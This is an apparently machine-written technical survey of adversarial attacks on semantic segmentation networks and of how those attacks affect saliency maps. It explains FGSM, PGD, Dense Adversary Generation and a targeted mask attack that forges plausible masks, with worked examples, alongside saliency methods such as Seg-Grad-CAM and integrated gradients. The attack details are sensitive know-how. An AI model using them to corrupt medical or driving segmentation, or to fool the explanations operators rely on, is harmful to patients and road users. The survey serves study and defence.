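# Adversarial perturbation and the saliency maps of semantic segmentation models

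## Segmentation networks and adversarial examples

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or tumour, to every pixel of an image. The result is a mask, an array with the same height and width as the image that holds the class of each pixel. Researchers on self-driving cars use masks to separate the road from the objects on it, and radiologists and surgeons use them to find the boundaries of organs and lesions in scans. Deep neural networks now produce nearly all such masks, but a person cannot tell from a network's millions of parameters why it classified one pixel as road and its neighbour as pavement.

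A saliency map is an image-sized map that scores how strongly each input pixel affects a chosen output of the network. Laid over the photograph as a heatmap, it lets a person check whether the label "car" depends on the car itself or on something next to it. The segmentation mask and the saliency map both depend on the image, so anyone who can alter the image can alter them too. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen by optimization to alter the network's output. Research on how these perturbations affect the saliency maps of segmentation networks is recent, and it borrows most of its tools from work on image classifiers, which assign one label to the whole image.

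### From pixels to a mask

The network takes a colour image of height $H$ and width $W$ as $3HW$ numbers. For each pixel, it outputs a logit, or raw score, for each of the $K$ classes.

Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) built *U-Net*, a network for microscope images with two paths. The contracting path alternates 3×3 convolutions, in which each output value is a weighted sum over a small neighbourhood, with pooling steps that keep the largest value in each 2×2 block, halving the height and width. After several halvings, each remaining value summarises a large patch of the image, but its position is coarse. The expanding path enlarges the feature maps again and restores fine detail by joining a copy of the matching-size map from the contracting path at each level. A final 1×1 convolution turns the 64 numbers at each pixel into $K$ logits.

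DeepLab, a family of networks from Google, loses less resolution than classification networks, which typically shrink their feature maps by a factor of 32 in each direction. In *Rethinking Atrous Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation*, Chen, Papandreou and colleagues (2017) removed the shrinking from the last layers and put gaps between the nine weights of each filter so that it still covers a wide area (the "atrous", or holed, convolution of the title). The network computes logits on a grid 8 or 16 times coarser than the image, then upsamples them to full size. One branch averages the last feature map over the whole image and feeds the average back to every position, so each logit can depend on every input pixel. A perturbation in one corner of the image can therefore change a label in another, and a saliency map can be bright outside the object it explains.

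The softmax function turns the logits $a_1,\dots,a_K$ at a pixel into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{a_j}}$$

Suppose that the logits at one pixel are 2.0 for road, 1.0 for pavement and −1.0 for car. Softmax gives about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, and the pixel is labelled "road" in the mask because that class has the highest score. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the mask would be the same without it. The mask also doesn't show the margin between classes. If the road logit were 1.1, the pixel would still be labelled "road", but a very slight change in the logits could change the label to "pavement".

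### Scoring a mask

The usual scores compare two masks one class at a time. Pixels that both masks give to the class are true positives (TP), pixels that only the predicted mask gives to it are false positives (FP), and pixels that only the reference mask gives to it are false negatives (FN). Intersection over union (IoU) and the Dice coefficient are then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}, \qquad \text{Dice} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

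Both run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average of IoU over the classes.

If a 10×10-pixel image contains a car five rows high and four columns wide, and the network predicts a car of the right size one column too far to the right, 15 pixels overlap, five are false positives and five are false negatives. The car's IoU is 15/25 = 0.60 and its Dice score is 30/40 = 0.75. The background has 75 true positives and the same ten errors, so its IoU is 75/85 ≈ 0.88, and the mean IoU is about 0.74. Pixel accuracy is 90%, which overstates the quality of a mask that misplaces a quarter of the car.

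For a single pair of regions, Dice = 2 IoU/(1 + IoU), so the two scores carry the same information. This formula does not hold for scores averaged over images. For example, one perfect prediction and one complete miss average to 0.5 on both scores, but the formula would convert a mean IoU of 0.5 to a Dice score of 0.67. Pang and Zhao (2026) point out in *From Formulas to Protocols* that, because IoU is a ratio, adding up the counts of all images before dividing can give different scores, and a different ranking, from averaging the IoU of each image.

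The choice especially affects small objects. Most benchmarks add up TP, FP and FN counts over the whole dataset before dividing, and Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023) show how much this favours large objects in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*. In one street-scene dataset, they found a car whose front wheel alone covers about 600,000 pixels and another car that covers only about 1,000. If those two regions made up the whole class, an attack that erased the small car would lower the class's IoU from 1 to 0.998. A nearly unchanged benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that an attack had no effect that matters to a driver.

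### Small changes in the worst direction

An attacker starts from an image $x$ and looks for a perturbation $\delta$ such that $x+\delta$ misleads the network. "Small" needs a definition, and the usual one is a norm, a single number for the size of $\delta$:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

An 8-bit image stores each colour value as an integer from 0 to 255. An L-infinity bound of 4 lets every value change by up to 4, so a value of 120 can end anywhere from 116 to 124. Papers that rescale images to the range 0 to 1 write this bound as 4/255. The L2 norm measures the total length of the change. A 512×512 colour image has 786,432 values. If each of them changes by 1, the L-infinity norm is 1 and the L2 norm is about 887. If a single value changes by 200, both norms are 200. Changing one value by 200 is therefore the smaller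 change under the L2 norm but by far the larger under the L-infinity norm. Neither norm models human eyesight, and results under one do not carry over to the other.

The attacker also needs a loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets worse. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class $y$. Let $g_i$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the input value $i$. A small perturbation raises the loss by approximately $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$, and under an L-infinity bound $\varepsilon$ this sum is largest when every $\delta_i$ equals $\varepsilon$ times the sign of $g_i$. Hundreds of thousands of tiny contributions then all raise the loss, whereas those from random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the derivatives in the 512×512 image were equally large, the aligned perturbation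 would raise the loss about 887 times as much as a typical random one. The approximation is crude for a deep network, but it explains why a network can tolerate visible noise and still fail on a change too small to see.

A single step of this kind is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many shorter steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test for classifiers. One step is

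$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge. With $\varepsilon = 4$ and $\alpha = 1$, a colour value that starts at 120 and has a positive derivative throughout climbs to 124 in four steps. The fifth step takes it to 125 and the projection returns it to 124. The procedure only finds a local maximum of the loss, so one might expect its success to depend on luck. For five images from each of two small classification benchmarks, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the image, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

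Attacks on segmentation networks replace the single loss with an average of the losses at all pixels. Dense attacks, which target many or all pixels, differ mainly in how they weight that average. In *TsallisPGD*, Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) ran several of them for 300 steps on the segmentation network PSPNet, using Cityscapes street scenes. Its mIoU was 68.6% on clean images, and the strongest attacks reduced it to 0.0% with perturbations bounded by 1/255, one unit on the 8-bit scale. Training on adversarial examples helps considerably: another network trained this way scored 75.2% on clean PASCAL VOC photographs and 64.7% under the strongest attack at 4/255.

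Even smaller changes have an effect. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) tested bounds as small as a quarter of a unit, and even then every segmentation network lost at least 9% of its clean IoU. Saving the image as an ordinary file rounds its values to whole numbers, which usually removes a perturbation that small, so an attacker would have to feed the network unrounded values.

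### What the attacker aims at and what the attacker knows

The PGD step above is untargeted, meaning that it raises the loss of the correct answer without aiming for a particular wrong one. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance, puts it into the loss in place of the correct one, and lowers the loss instead of raising it, so the plus sign before $\alpha$ becomes a minus. The target is a single label for a classifier, but for a segmentation network it can be a whole mask, such as one that shows a street without its pedestrians.

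All of this assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the network's structure and weights and can therefore compute gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can at most send images to the network and observe its outputs, or build the perturbation on a different network and hope that it transfers.

Arnab and colleagues measured how adversarial perturbations bounded at 8 units transfer between segmentation networks. A targeted iterative attack built on one version of DeepLab left that network with 15.5% of its clean IoU, while FCN8, an older segmentation network with the same underlying classifier design, kept 80.3% under the same perturbations. Single-step FGSM did less damage to DeepLab but more to FCN8, leaving them with 37.7% and 63.5% of their clean IoU. The attack that does the most damage in white-box tests may therefore be less of a threat to a system whose weights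 are secret.

Secrecy is a poor defence, though. Arnab and colleagues also found that random JPEG compression or blurring of the input seemed to protect DeepLab well, but most of that protection vanished when the attack averaged its gradient over the random transformations. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. White-box tests follow that principle and give the more cautious estimate of what a network can withstand.

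### Attacks on the mask and attacks on the map

When a saliency map accompanies the segmentation mask, an attacker can target either one. Gipiskis, Chiaro and colleagues (2023) tried both on segmentation networks in *The Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Interpretable Semantic Segmentation in Cyber–Physical Systems*. In one set of experiments, they changed the mask using an attack called Dense Adversary Generation and observed the effect on the saliency map. In the other, they attacked the saliency map itself.

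When the mask changes, the saliency map normally changes too, which is reasonable because it now explains a different output. Whether the change in the map reveals the attack matters most when the attack is hard to see in the mask. For this reason, *Post-Hoc Explainable Semantic Image Segmentation* (Gipiškis, 2025) concentrates on attacks that move a segmented region by a few pixels and keep its area. An operator would notice a missing object but could easily overlook a region of the right size and shape that is slightly out of place, like the car in the 10×10 example. Position is critical in fruit pitting, and one of the datasets in this work comes from a maker of fruit-pitting machines.

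An explanation attack changes the saliency map while keeping the network's output nearly the same. The map is then at fault, or at least suspect, because it changes even though the network's decision appears not to. This puts anyone who uses the map to check the network at risk, because they see a correct segmentation mask alongside an explanation that the attacker chose.

Most of what researchers know about explanation attacks comes from classifiers. Gipiškis, Tsai and Kurasova (2024), in *Explainable AI (XAI) in image segmentation in medicine, industry, and beyond*, note that the literature on explanations has dealt mainly with classification, and *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) makes a similar point about adversarial robustness. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) describes the attack on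 a classifier's explanation as the same signed gradient step, with the change in the explanation in place of the loss. The perturbation must stay within $\varepsilon$, and the predicted class must not change.

That last condition has no equally simple counterpart in segmentation. A 512×512 mask holds 262,144 labels, and an attack that flips forty of them has changed the output, if only slightly. An experimenter has to decide how much change to ignore, and can set the limit, for example, as a minimum IoU or Dice score between the masks before and after the attack. Even if the mask is identical, the logits can change, because the mask fixes only which logit is highest at each pixel. The road pixel from earlier keeps its label when its leading logit falls from 2.0 to 1.1, but the network's confidence has dropped sharply, and a saliency map computed from the logits may have changed for that reason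 alone. It is harder to design an attack that preserves the logits than one that preserves only the mask.

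## What a saliency map shows for a segmentation network

A gradient describes how one number responds to small changes in the input. For an image classifier, the obvious number is the logit of the predicted class. A segmentation network that distinguishes 21 classes in a 512×512 image outputs about 5.5 million logits, so anyone who wants a gradient map must first reduce them to a single number. Several ways of doing this exist, and they give different maps for the same image.

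### One number from many logits

The simplest choice is the logit of one class at one output pixel. Its gradient is easy to compute, but as Gipiškis points out, a person would have to look through thousands of such maps to understand one class in one image. The usual remedy is to add up the logits of the class over a set of output pixels, the explained region $A$. If $a_c(p)$ is the logit of class $c$ at output pixel $p$, the explained number and its vanilla gradient map are

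$$S_{c,A}(x)=\sum_{p\in A} a_c(p), \qquad G_A(x,c)=\frac{\partial S_{c,A}(x)}{\partial x}.$$

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the map for a region is the sum of the maps for its pixels, and effects can cancel. If brightening an input pixel raises the "car" logit at one place in $A$ and lowers it equally at another, the map is zero at that pixel even though both logits depend on it.

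Researchers choose $A$ in different ways. Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, allow $A$ to be a single pixel, the pixels of one object or the whole image. *Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis* (2025) uses the pixels that the network labelled as polyp. Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2026), in *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, average the logits over the entire output. If $A$ is fixed, averaging instead of summing only rescales the map, but this matters when comparing regions of different sizes or applying a fixed threshold. If $A$ is taken from the predicted mask, an adversarial perturbation that alters the mask also alters $A$.

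The map is computed from logits rather than probabilities because the gradient of a softmax probability shrinks as the network becomes confident. The derivative of the probability with respect to its own logit is $p_c(1-p_c)$, which is about 0.21 for the earlier road pixel, where the probability is 0.705, but only 0.001 where the probability is 0.999. A gradient map of summed probabilities would therefore give most weight to pixels where the network is unsure, often along the edges of objects, and almost none to a confidently labelled interior. Logits avoid this problem but have another. Adding the same quantity to all $K$ logits at a pixel doesn't change the probabilities or the mask, but it does change the gradient of every logit if the quantity varies with the image. Two networks can thus produce the same probabilities for every image and still have different saliency maps.

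### A network small enough to check by hand

Take an "image" that is a row of ten pixels, and a network with one class whose logit at pixel $i$ is

$$a(i)=x(i-1)+2x(i)+x(i+1),$$

where pixels beyond the ends count as zero. Let $A$ be pixels 3 to 5. Adding the three logits gives

$$S = x(2)+3x(3)+4x(4)+3x(5)+x(6),$$

so the map over pixels 2 to 6 is 1, 3, 4, 3, 1, and it is zero everywhere else. Pixel 4 scores highest because it enters all three logits. Pixels 2 and 6 lie outside $A$ and still have a score, because the filter reaches one pixel to either side.

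If $A$ moves two pixels to the right, to pixels 5 to 7, the same five numbers appear over pixels 4 to 8, and the two maps overlap in only 5 of their 12 units of saliency. This network's gradients don't depend on the image, so a black row, a bright row and random noise all give the same map for a given $A$. If an attack shifts the mask by two pixels and an experimenter recomputes the map over the new mask, the map will look badly disrupted, even though each logit still depends on its inputs in the same way. If $A$ covers the whole row, the map is 4 at every pixel except the two ends, where it is 3, so it is useless for finding an object.

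In a real network the gradients vary with the image, because many units pass a signal on only when it is positive. A change in the map can therefore come from the image, from the region $A$, or from both. Computing the attacked image's map twice, once over the old region and once over the new one, separates the two effects.

### Turning gradients into a picture

The vanilla gradient of a colour image has three signed values at each pixel, one per colour channel. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, sum the absolute values over the channels to get one score per pixel. Whether to discard the sign depends on the images. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) discuss this choice for classifiers in *SmoothGrad*. In a dataset of digits that are always white, a positive gradient indicates evidence for the class. But a ball may be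 darker than its background in one photograph and lighter in another, so the sign flips although the ball matters equally in both. Taking absolute values removes that ambiguity, but it also hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the output being explained.

A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and a colour scale that covers them can leave the map almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile. Gipiškis uses a threshold (100 in his illustrations) to reduce the map to two values, making a car in a drone photograph or the cutting line of a peach easier to see. But thresholding hides every change that stays on one side of the threshold and exaggerates small changes that cross it.

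Even after such processing, vanilla gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives themselves fluctuate over tiny distances. To check, they moved an image gradually towards a slightly noisy copy that a person could not tell from the original. The classifier labelled every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel swung widely. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of $n$ noisy copies:

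$$\hat G_A(x,c)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}G_A(x+\eta_k,c), \qquad \eta_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

For their image classifier, a noise level $\sigma$ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and the maps changed little beyond 50 copies. Gipiškis also uses 50 noisy copies for segmentation networks, because more copies took longer and usually didn't make the map clearer. This requires 50 gradient computations instead of one, and he leaves SmoothGrad out where the vanilla map is already readable. For a segmentation network, $A$ has to stay the same for all the copies, or the average mixes maps of different regions. SmoothGrad changes nothing on the ten-pixel network, because the gradient there is constant.

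Averaging makes a saliency map cleaner but not necessarily more accurate. Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye and left open the possibility that the scattered pixels are central to the network's decision, in which case averaging removes real information.

### Integrated gradients

Vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad both measure the response to small changes around the image. A feature can matter a great deal and still have a small gradient: once a car's wheels are plainly visible, a little more contrast barely raises the "car" logit. Integrated gradients address this by following a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, often black, to the actual image $x$, and averaging the gradient along the way:

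$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_{c,A}\big(x'+\beta(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\beta.$$

The integrated gradients scores of all input values add up to $S_{c,A}(x)-S_{c,A}(x')$, a property called completeness. The vanilla gradient lacks this property. In the ten-pixel network, let pixels 3 to 5 and pixel 9 have the value 1 and all others 0. With $A$ at pixels 3 to 5 and a black baseline, integrated gradients assign scores of 3, 4 and 3 to those pixels and 0 to all others. These scores add up to 10, the sum of the three logits, whereas the vanilla map adds up to 12 for any image.

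You and Reyes (2022), in *Influence of contrast and texture based image modifications on the performance*, adapted the method to a U-Net that segments brain tissue in magnetic resonance images. They explain the sum of class probabilities over all 288×288 output pixels and approximate the integral in steps of 1/16. Using probabilities is less of a problem here than with a vanilla gradient, because the path also passes through images with intermediate class probabilities. For grey matter, the maps of their best models concentrated near the border with white matter, while those of poorly performing models spread into the interior of the white matter. They compared the maps visually and only on a subset of the scans, because computing them for every scan was too demanding.

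The choice of baseline also shapes the map. Because the formula multiplies by $x_i-x'_i$, a black pixel always scores zero against a black baseline. If a network correctly labels a black ball on a white background, the ball would still be missing from the map.

### Maps from a layer inside the network

Another family of methods stops the gradient at an intermediate layer. Such a layer outputs a stack of feature maps $F^1,F^2,\dots$, coarse grids that record where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM, a popular method for classifiers, weights these grids by their gradients and adds them up. Vinogradova and colleagues turned it into Seg-Grad-CAM by replacing the classifier's logit with the summed logits over $A$:

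$$w_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial S_{c,A}}{\partial F^k_{uv}}, \qquad L=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_kF^k\Big).$$

The first formula averages the gradient over all $N$ positions of a feature map, giving one weight per map. The second adds up the weighted maps and applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero so that only evidence for the class remains. The result must then be enlarged to the size of the image.

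The heatmap also depends on the layer used to compute it. In a U-Net trained on Cityscapes street scenes, Vinogradova and colleagues found the layers at the bottleneck, between the contracting and expanding paths, the most informative. Early layers gave heatmaps of edges, and heatmaps from layers nearer the output looked more like the mask. In one bottleneck heatmap for "sky", computed over the whole image, the brightest area was a tree. The network may use treetops to recognise sky, but the heatmap is weak evidence of this because the method's averaging discards where in the feature map the gradient was large. A heatmap can therefore be bright at places that had no influence on the explained pixels.

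Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau, in *Seg-XRes-CAM*, set out to fix this. Their method divides the gradient grid into windows, takes the mean or maximum within each, enlarges the result back to the size of the feature map and multiplies position by position:

$$L=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \text{Up}\Big[\text{Pool}\Big(\frac{\partial S_{c,A}}{\partial F^k}\Big)\Big]\odot F^k\Big).$$

With mean pooling, a window as large as the feature map reproduces Seg-Grad-CAM. A 1×1 window keeps all spatial detail and corresponds to HiResCAM, an earlier method for classifiers. *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024) also extends HiResCAM to segmentation.

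We can see the difference in the ten-pixel network by using its input as the only feature map. The gradients add up to 12, so Seg-Grad-CAM's single weight is their mean, 12/10 = 1.2. The table lists the maps over pixels 2 to 9, where the image values are 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1.

| Method | $A$ = pixels 3–5 | $A$ = pixels 5–7 |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 1, 3, 4, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 3, 4, 3, 1, 0 |
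| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0, 3, 4, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Seg-Grad-CAM | 0, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 0, 0, 0, 1.2 | 0, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 0, 0, 0, 1.2 |
| Seg-XRes-CAM, 1×1 window | 0, 3, 4, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Seg-Grad-CAM highlights pixel 9, which influences none of the explained logits, and its map stays the same when $A$ moves. Seg-XRes-CAM agrees with integrated gradients here only because the network is linear. Hasany and colleagues also found, in photographs and abdominal scans, that Seg-Grad-CAM's heatmaps showed little relation to the region they were supposed to explain, while Seg-XRes-CAM's were more local. They compared the maps by eye, and they concede that Seg-XRes-CAM's maps are often so fine that the highlighted pixels alone would not be enough for the segmentation. Seg-XRes-CAM also requires the user to choose a window size and a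 type of pooling.

Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025), in *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation*, are more critical of both Seg-Grad-CAM and Seg-XRes-CAM. In a driving scene, Seg-Grad-CAM's averaging made nearly every pixel appear to contribute to "road marks", and removing it made the map much more plausible. They also require that the scores in a map add up to the logits it explains. In the ten-pixel example, Seg-Grad-CAM's scores add up to 4.8 instead of 10. Seg-XRes-CAM meets this requirement in that example, but in general its pooling and its clipping of negative values break the equality.

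These choices visibly change the map. Talies and colleagues applied seven methods of this family to one prediction by a network that locates the tip of a crack in metal. The heatmaps differed considerably, more than they usually do for classifiers, and changing the layer or the explained number altered them further. Anyone comparing maps before and after an attack therefore has to keep the method, the layer and the explained number constant.

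### What a map adds to a mask

A classifier's label "dog" doesn't give the dog's location, which a saliency map can help to show. A segmentation mask already outlines the dog, so one might think that the salient region is simply the object itself and that a separate explanation would be redundant. Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean (2024) report this objection in *MiSuRe Is All You Need to Explain Your Image Segmentation*.

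The objection confuses where an object is with what its label depends on. Hoyer and colleagues designed grid saliency to examine the part of that dependence that lies outside the object. Despite its name it is not a gradient map. It searches for the smallest part of the surroundings that the network must see in order to label the object as confidently as before. Let $\tilde x_M$ be an image that keeps the object in full, keeps the surroundings where a mask $M$ is 1, and replaces the rest with a constant colour. With $f_c(p;x)$ as the network's score for class $c$ at pixel $p$, the method minimises

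$$\lambda\|M\|_1+\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{p\in A}\max\big(f_c(p;x)-f_c(p;\tilde x_M),\,0\big),$$

where $\|M\|_1$ is the sum of the mask's values. The first term favours a small $M$, the second penalises any loss of score inside the object, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If the object alone is enough, $M$ can be empty.

In one Cityscapes scene, the network correctly labelled a person on a motorbike as "rider", and the context map highlighted the motorbike. The segmentation mask shows both objects, but not that the rider label depends on the motorbike. In a second scene, the network labelled a cyclist's legs "rider" and upper body "person", and the bicycle was salient only for the legs. The pattern was similar over 500 validation images. Bicycles accounted for 22% of the context saliency for correctly labelled riders and 10% for riders mislabelled as "person", while the share for buildings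 rose from 11% to 24%.

A photograph of a cow on a road gives more direct evidence than those correlations. The network labelled the cow "horse", and grid saliency pointed to the surroundings as the reason. When Hoyer and colleagues removed the surroundings, the network labelled the cow correctly. Gipiškis considers explanations of segmentation most useful when the segmentation is wrong, as it was here.

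It is less certain that gradient maps can do this. Hoyer and colleagues built a test with a known answer from small images of handwritten digits, in which one digit always appeared with a particular background texture in either the upper or the lower half. Networks trained on these images did worse on that digit once the link was removed, which showed that they had learned it. Grid saliency placed over 90% of its context saliency in the correct half. Vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, all computed over the digit's region and restricted to the background, placed about 50% there, no better than chance. The test is artificial and the maps were coarse, but the result comes from segmentation and is evidence against the kind of map that most explanation attacks target.

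MiSuRe, short for "minimally sufficient region", can also remove parts of the object itself. It starts from the predicted mask, blanks out everything else and expands the visible area until the network's new mask matches the original with a Dice score above 0.9. An optimiser then removes as much of that area as possible while keeping the two masks similar. On everyday photographs, the remaining region was on average about a fifth the size of the object and lay mostly along its outline, yet the network's mask still matched the original with a mean Dice score of 0.81. On abdominal scans, the region was more than 11 times the size of the organ, with a Dice score of about 0.8. Hasany and colleagues suggest that organs require more context because they resemble the tissue around them, but they have not tested this. A sufficient region is not always the one the network uses in the intact image,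 because partly blanked images differ from its training data. The results are still evidence against the idea that the mask is its own explanation.

In the same work, Hasany and colleagues trained a second classifier for each of eight organs to judge from the saliency map alone whether the segmentation was correct, which would help where no reference mask exists. Accuracy ranged from 77% for the stomach to 98% for the pancreas. However, the pancreas had the lowest area under the curve of the eight, at 0.72. This measures how well a classifier ranks correct cases above incorrect ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), so the high accuracy probably reflects a test set in which nearly all the cases were of one kind. For the left kidney, accuracy was 95% and the area under the curve was 0.98.

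## How attacks on whole segmentation masks are built

An attack on a whole mask has to change as many labels as possible with a single perturbation, whereas an attack on a classifier has to change only one. The attacker can't change the labels one by one, because neighbouring logits depend on the same input values. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the logit at pixel 3 of the ten-pixel network and lower the one at pixel 5. Brightening pixel 4 raises both by the same amount, so the difference has to come from pixels 2, 3, 5 and 6. In a real network, one input value can affect thousands of logits, and the perturbation is a compromise among them.

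PGD reaches this compromise by adding up the cross-entropy of all pixels, which gives more weight to pixels that are already wrong. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to a pixel's logits is the vector of class probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct class. The length of this vector indicates how strongly the pixel influences the perturbation. For the earlier road pixel, with probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, the length is 0.39. Once an attack has turned the pixel into pavement, with probabilities of, for example, 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, the length is 1.39. For a pixel that the network labels correctly with a probability of 0.999, it is only about 0.001. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) derives upper and lower bounds on this length and shows that both rise as the probability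 of the correct class falls.

An attack that maximizes the loss can keep raising it on predictions that are already wrong. An attack on a classifier can stop as soon as the label flips, but an attack on a mask wastes most of its effort on pixels it has already fooled. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, tracked the loss while attacking PSPNet and found that pixels with wrong labels accounted for most of it. They measure progress by the share of wrong pixels instead, because raising the loss on a pixel that is already wrong doesn't increase that share. Most dense attacks since 2017 are designed to keep fooled pixels from dominating the loss.

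### Dense Adversary Generation

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, dropped the misclassified pixels from the sum. Their algorithm, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), first assigns each pixel a wrong target class. For every image, it draws a random permutation $\pi$ of the classes in which no class stays in place. In one image, it might assign the target "car" to all road pixels and "sky" to all car pixels.

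At iteration $m$, the network labels the current image, and DAG collects the active set $T_m$, the pixels that still have their correct label. Writing $l(p)$ for the true class of pixel $p$, it then computes

$$r_m=\sum_{p\in T_m}\Big[\nabla_x\, a_{\pi(l(p))}(p)-\nabla_x\, a_{l(p)}(p)\Big].$$

Moving the image along $r_m$ raises the logits of the wrong classes and lowers those of the true ones. For the active pixels of one true class, the formula is the difference between two vanilla gradient maps of the kind described in the previous section, the wrong class's map minus the true class's. Both maps take those pixels as the explained region.

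DAG then rescales $r_m$ so that its largest entry has size $\gamma$, and adds the result to the image:

$$r'_m=\frac{\gamma}{\|r_m\|_\infty}\,r_m, \qquad \gamma=0.5.$$

On the 0-to-255 colour scale used here, each step moves the most sensitive value by half a unit and all others by less, in proportion to their derivatives. A PGD step, by contrast, moves nearly every value by the full step size. The loop ends when the active set is empty or after 200 iterations.

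DAG has no projection step to limit the total change, so 200 steps of 0.5 could in principle move a value by 100 units. In practice the perturbations were small, with a root-mean-square change per pixel between 0.6 and 0.8 of a unit. The loop took 32 iterations on average for a network built on the classifier AlexNet and 54 for one built on VGG, which caps the change at about 16 and 27 units for a typical image. The size still differs from image to image, so a DAG result is not directly comparable with a result at a fixed bound such as 8/255 unless the experimenter clips the perturbation or reports its size.

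On PASCAL VOC photographs, DAG lowered the mIoU of four networks, which had ranged from 48% to 67%, to about 4%. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation, which keeps its size but destroys its pattern, the mIoU stayed within 0.02 points of the clean score. They also attacked two networks with the same image by adding together the perturbations made for each. The perturbation for the AlexNet-based network hardly affected the VGG-based one, and vice versa, but their sum brought the mIoU of both below 5%.

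DAG removes a pixel from the active set as soon as it has any wrong label, even if that label is not the one assigned to it. Suppose the earlier road pixel was assigned the class "car". If a few steps bring its logits for road, pavement and car to 1.2, 1.3 and 0.1, the pixel is now labelled "pavement" and DAG stops working on it. This may be why the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes the attack as non-targeted, although every pixel has a target. Xie and colleagues also did not attack pixels of the background class, for ease of implementation, and these make up about three quarters of PASCAL VOC. In experiments that use DAG to disturb saliency maps, these two details determine which region and which class the second map explains.

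### Choosing a false mask

Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, criticise DAG because randomly permuting the classes produces masks that no operator would believe. In a medical scan, the shape of the predicted region immediately reveals the tampering. Their Adaptive Segmentation Mask Attack pushes the prediction towards a target mask that the attacker has chosen in full. To keep the target realistic, they use the mask of another, randomly chosen image from the same dataset, so that the model's prediction for one patient's scan has the outline of another patient's optic disc or skin lesion.

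Let $t(p)$ be the class of pixel $p$ in the target mask, and let $D_n$ be the set of pixels whose current label still differs from it. The attack updates the image by

$$x_{n+1}=x_n+\alpha_n\,\nabla_x\sum_{p\in D_n}a_{t(p)}(p), \qquad \alpha_n=\beta\cdot\text{IoU}_n+\tau,$$

where $a$ is the network's output score, $\text{IoU}_n$ is the overlap between the current mask and the target, and $\beta$ and $\tau$ are small constants. As more pixels reach their target class, fewer contribute to the gradient and the update would shrink. The multiplier $\alpha_n$ grows with the overlap to compensate.

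Ozbulak and colleagues tested the parts separately on two U-Nets, with 1,000 adversarial examples for each setting. When every pixel contributed at every step, the mean IoU between the final mask and the target was only 47% for optic discs and 43% for skin lesions, even though pixel accuracy was 94% and 88%. Restricting the sum to $D_n$, which leaves out pixels already classified as the attacker wanted, raised the IoU to 94% and 89% and made the perturbation smaller. The growing multiplier added three points for optic discs and none for lesions.

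They describe the perturbations as mostly invisible, and the L2 norms are low, at 2.47 and 3.88 for images scaled from 0 to 1. But the largest change to any single value averaged 0.17 and 0.16, which is more than 40 units on the 8-bit scale and about five times the bound of 8 that most later work uses.

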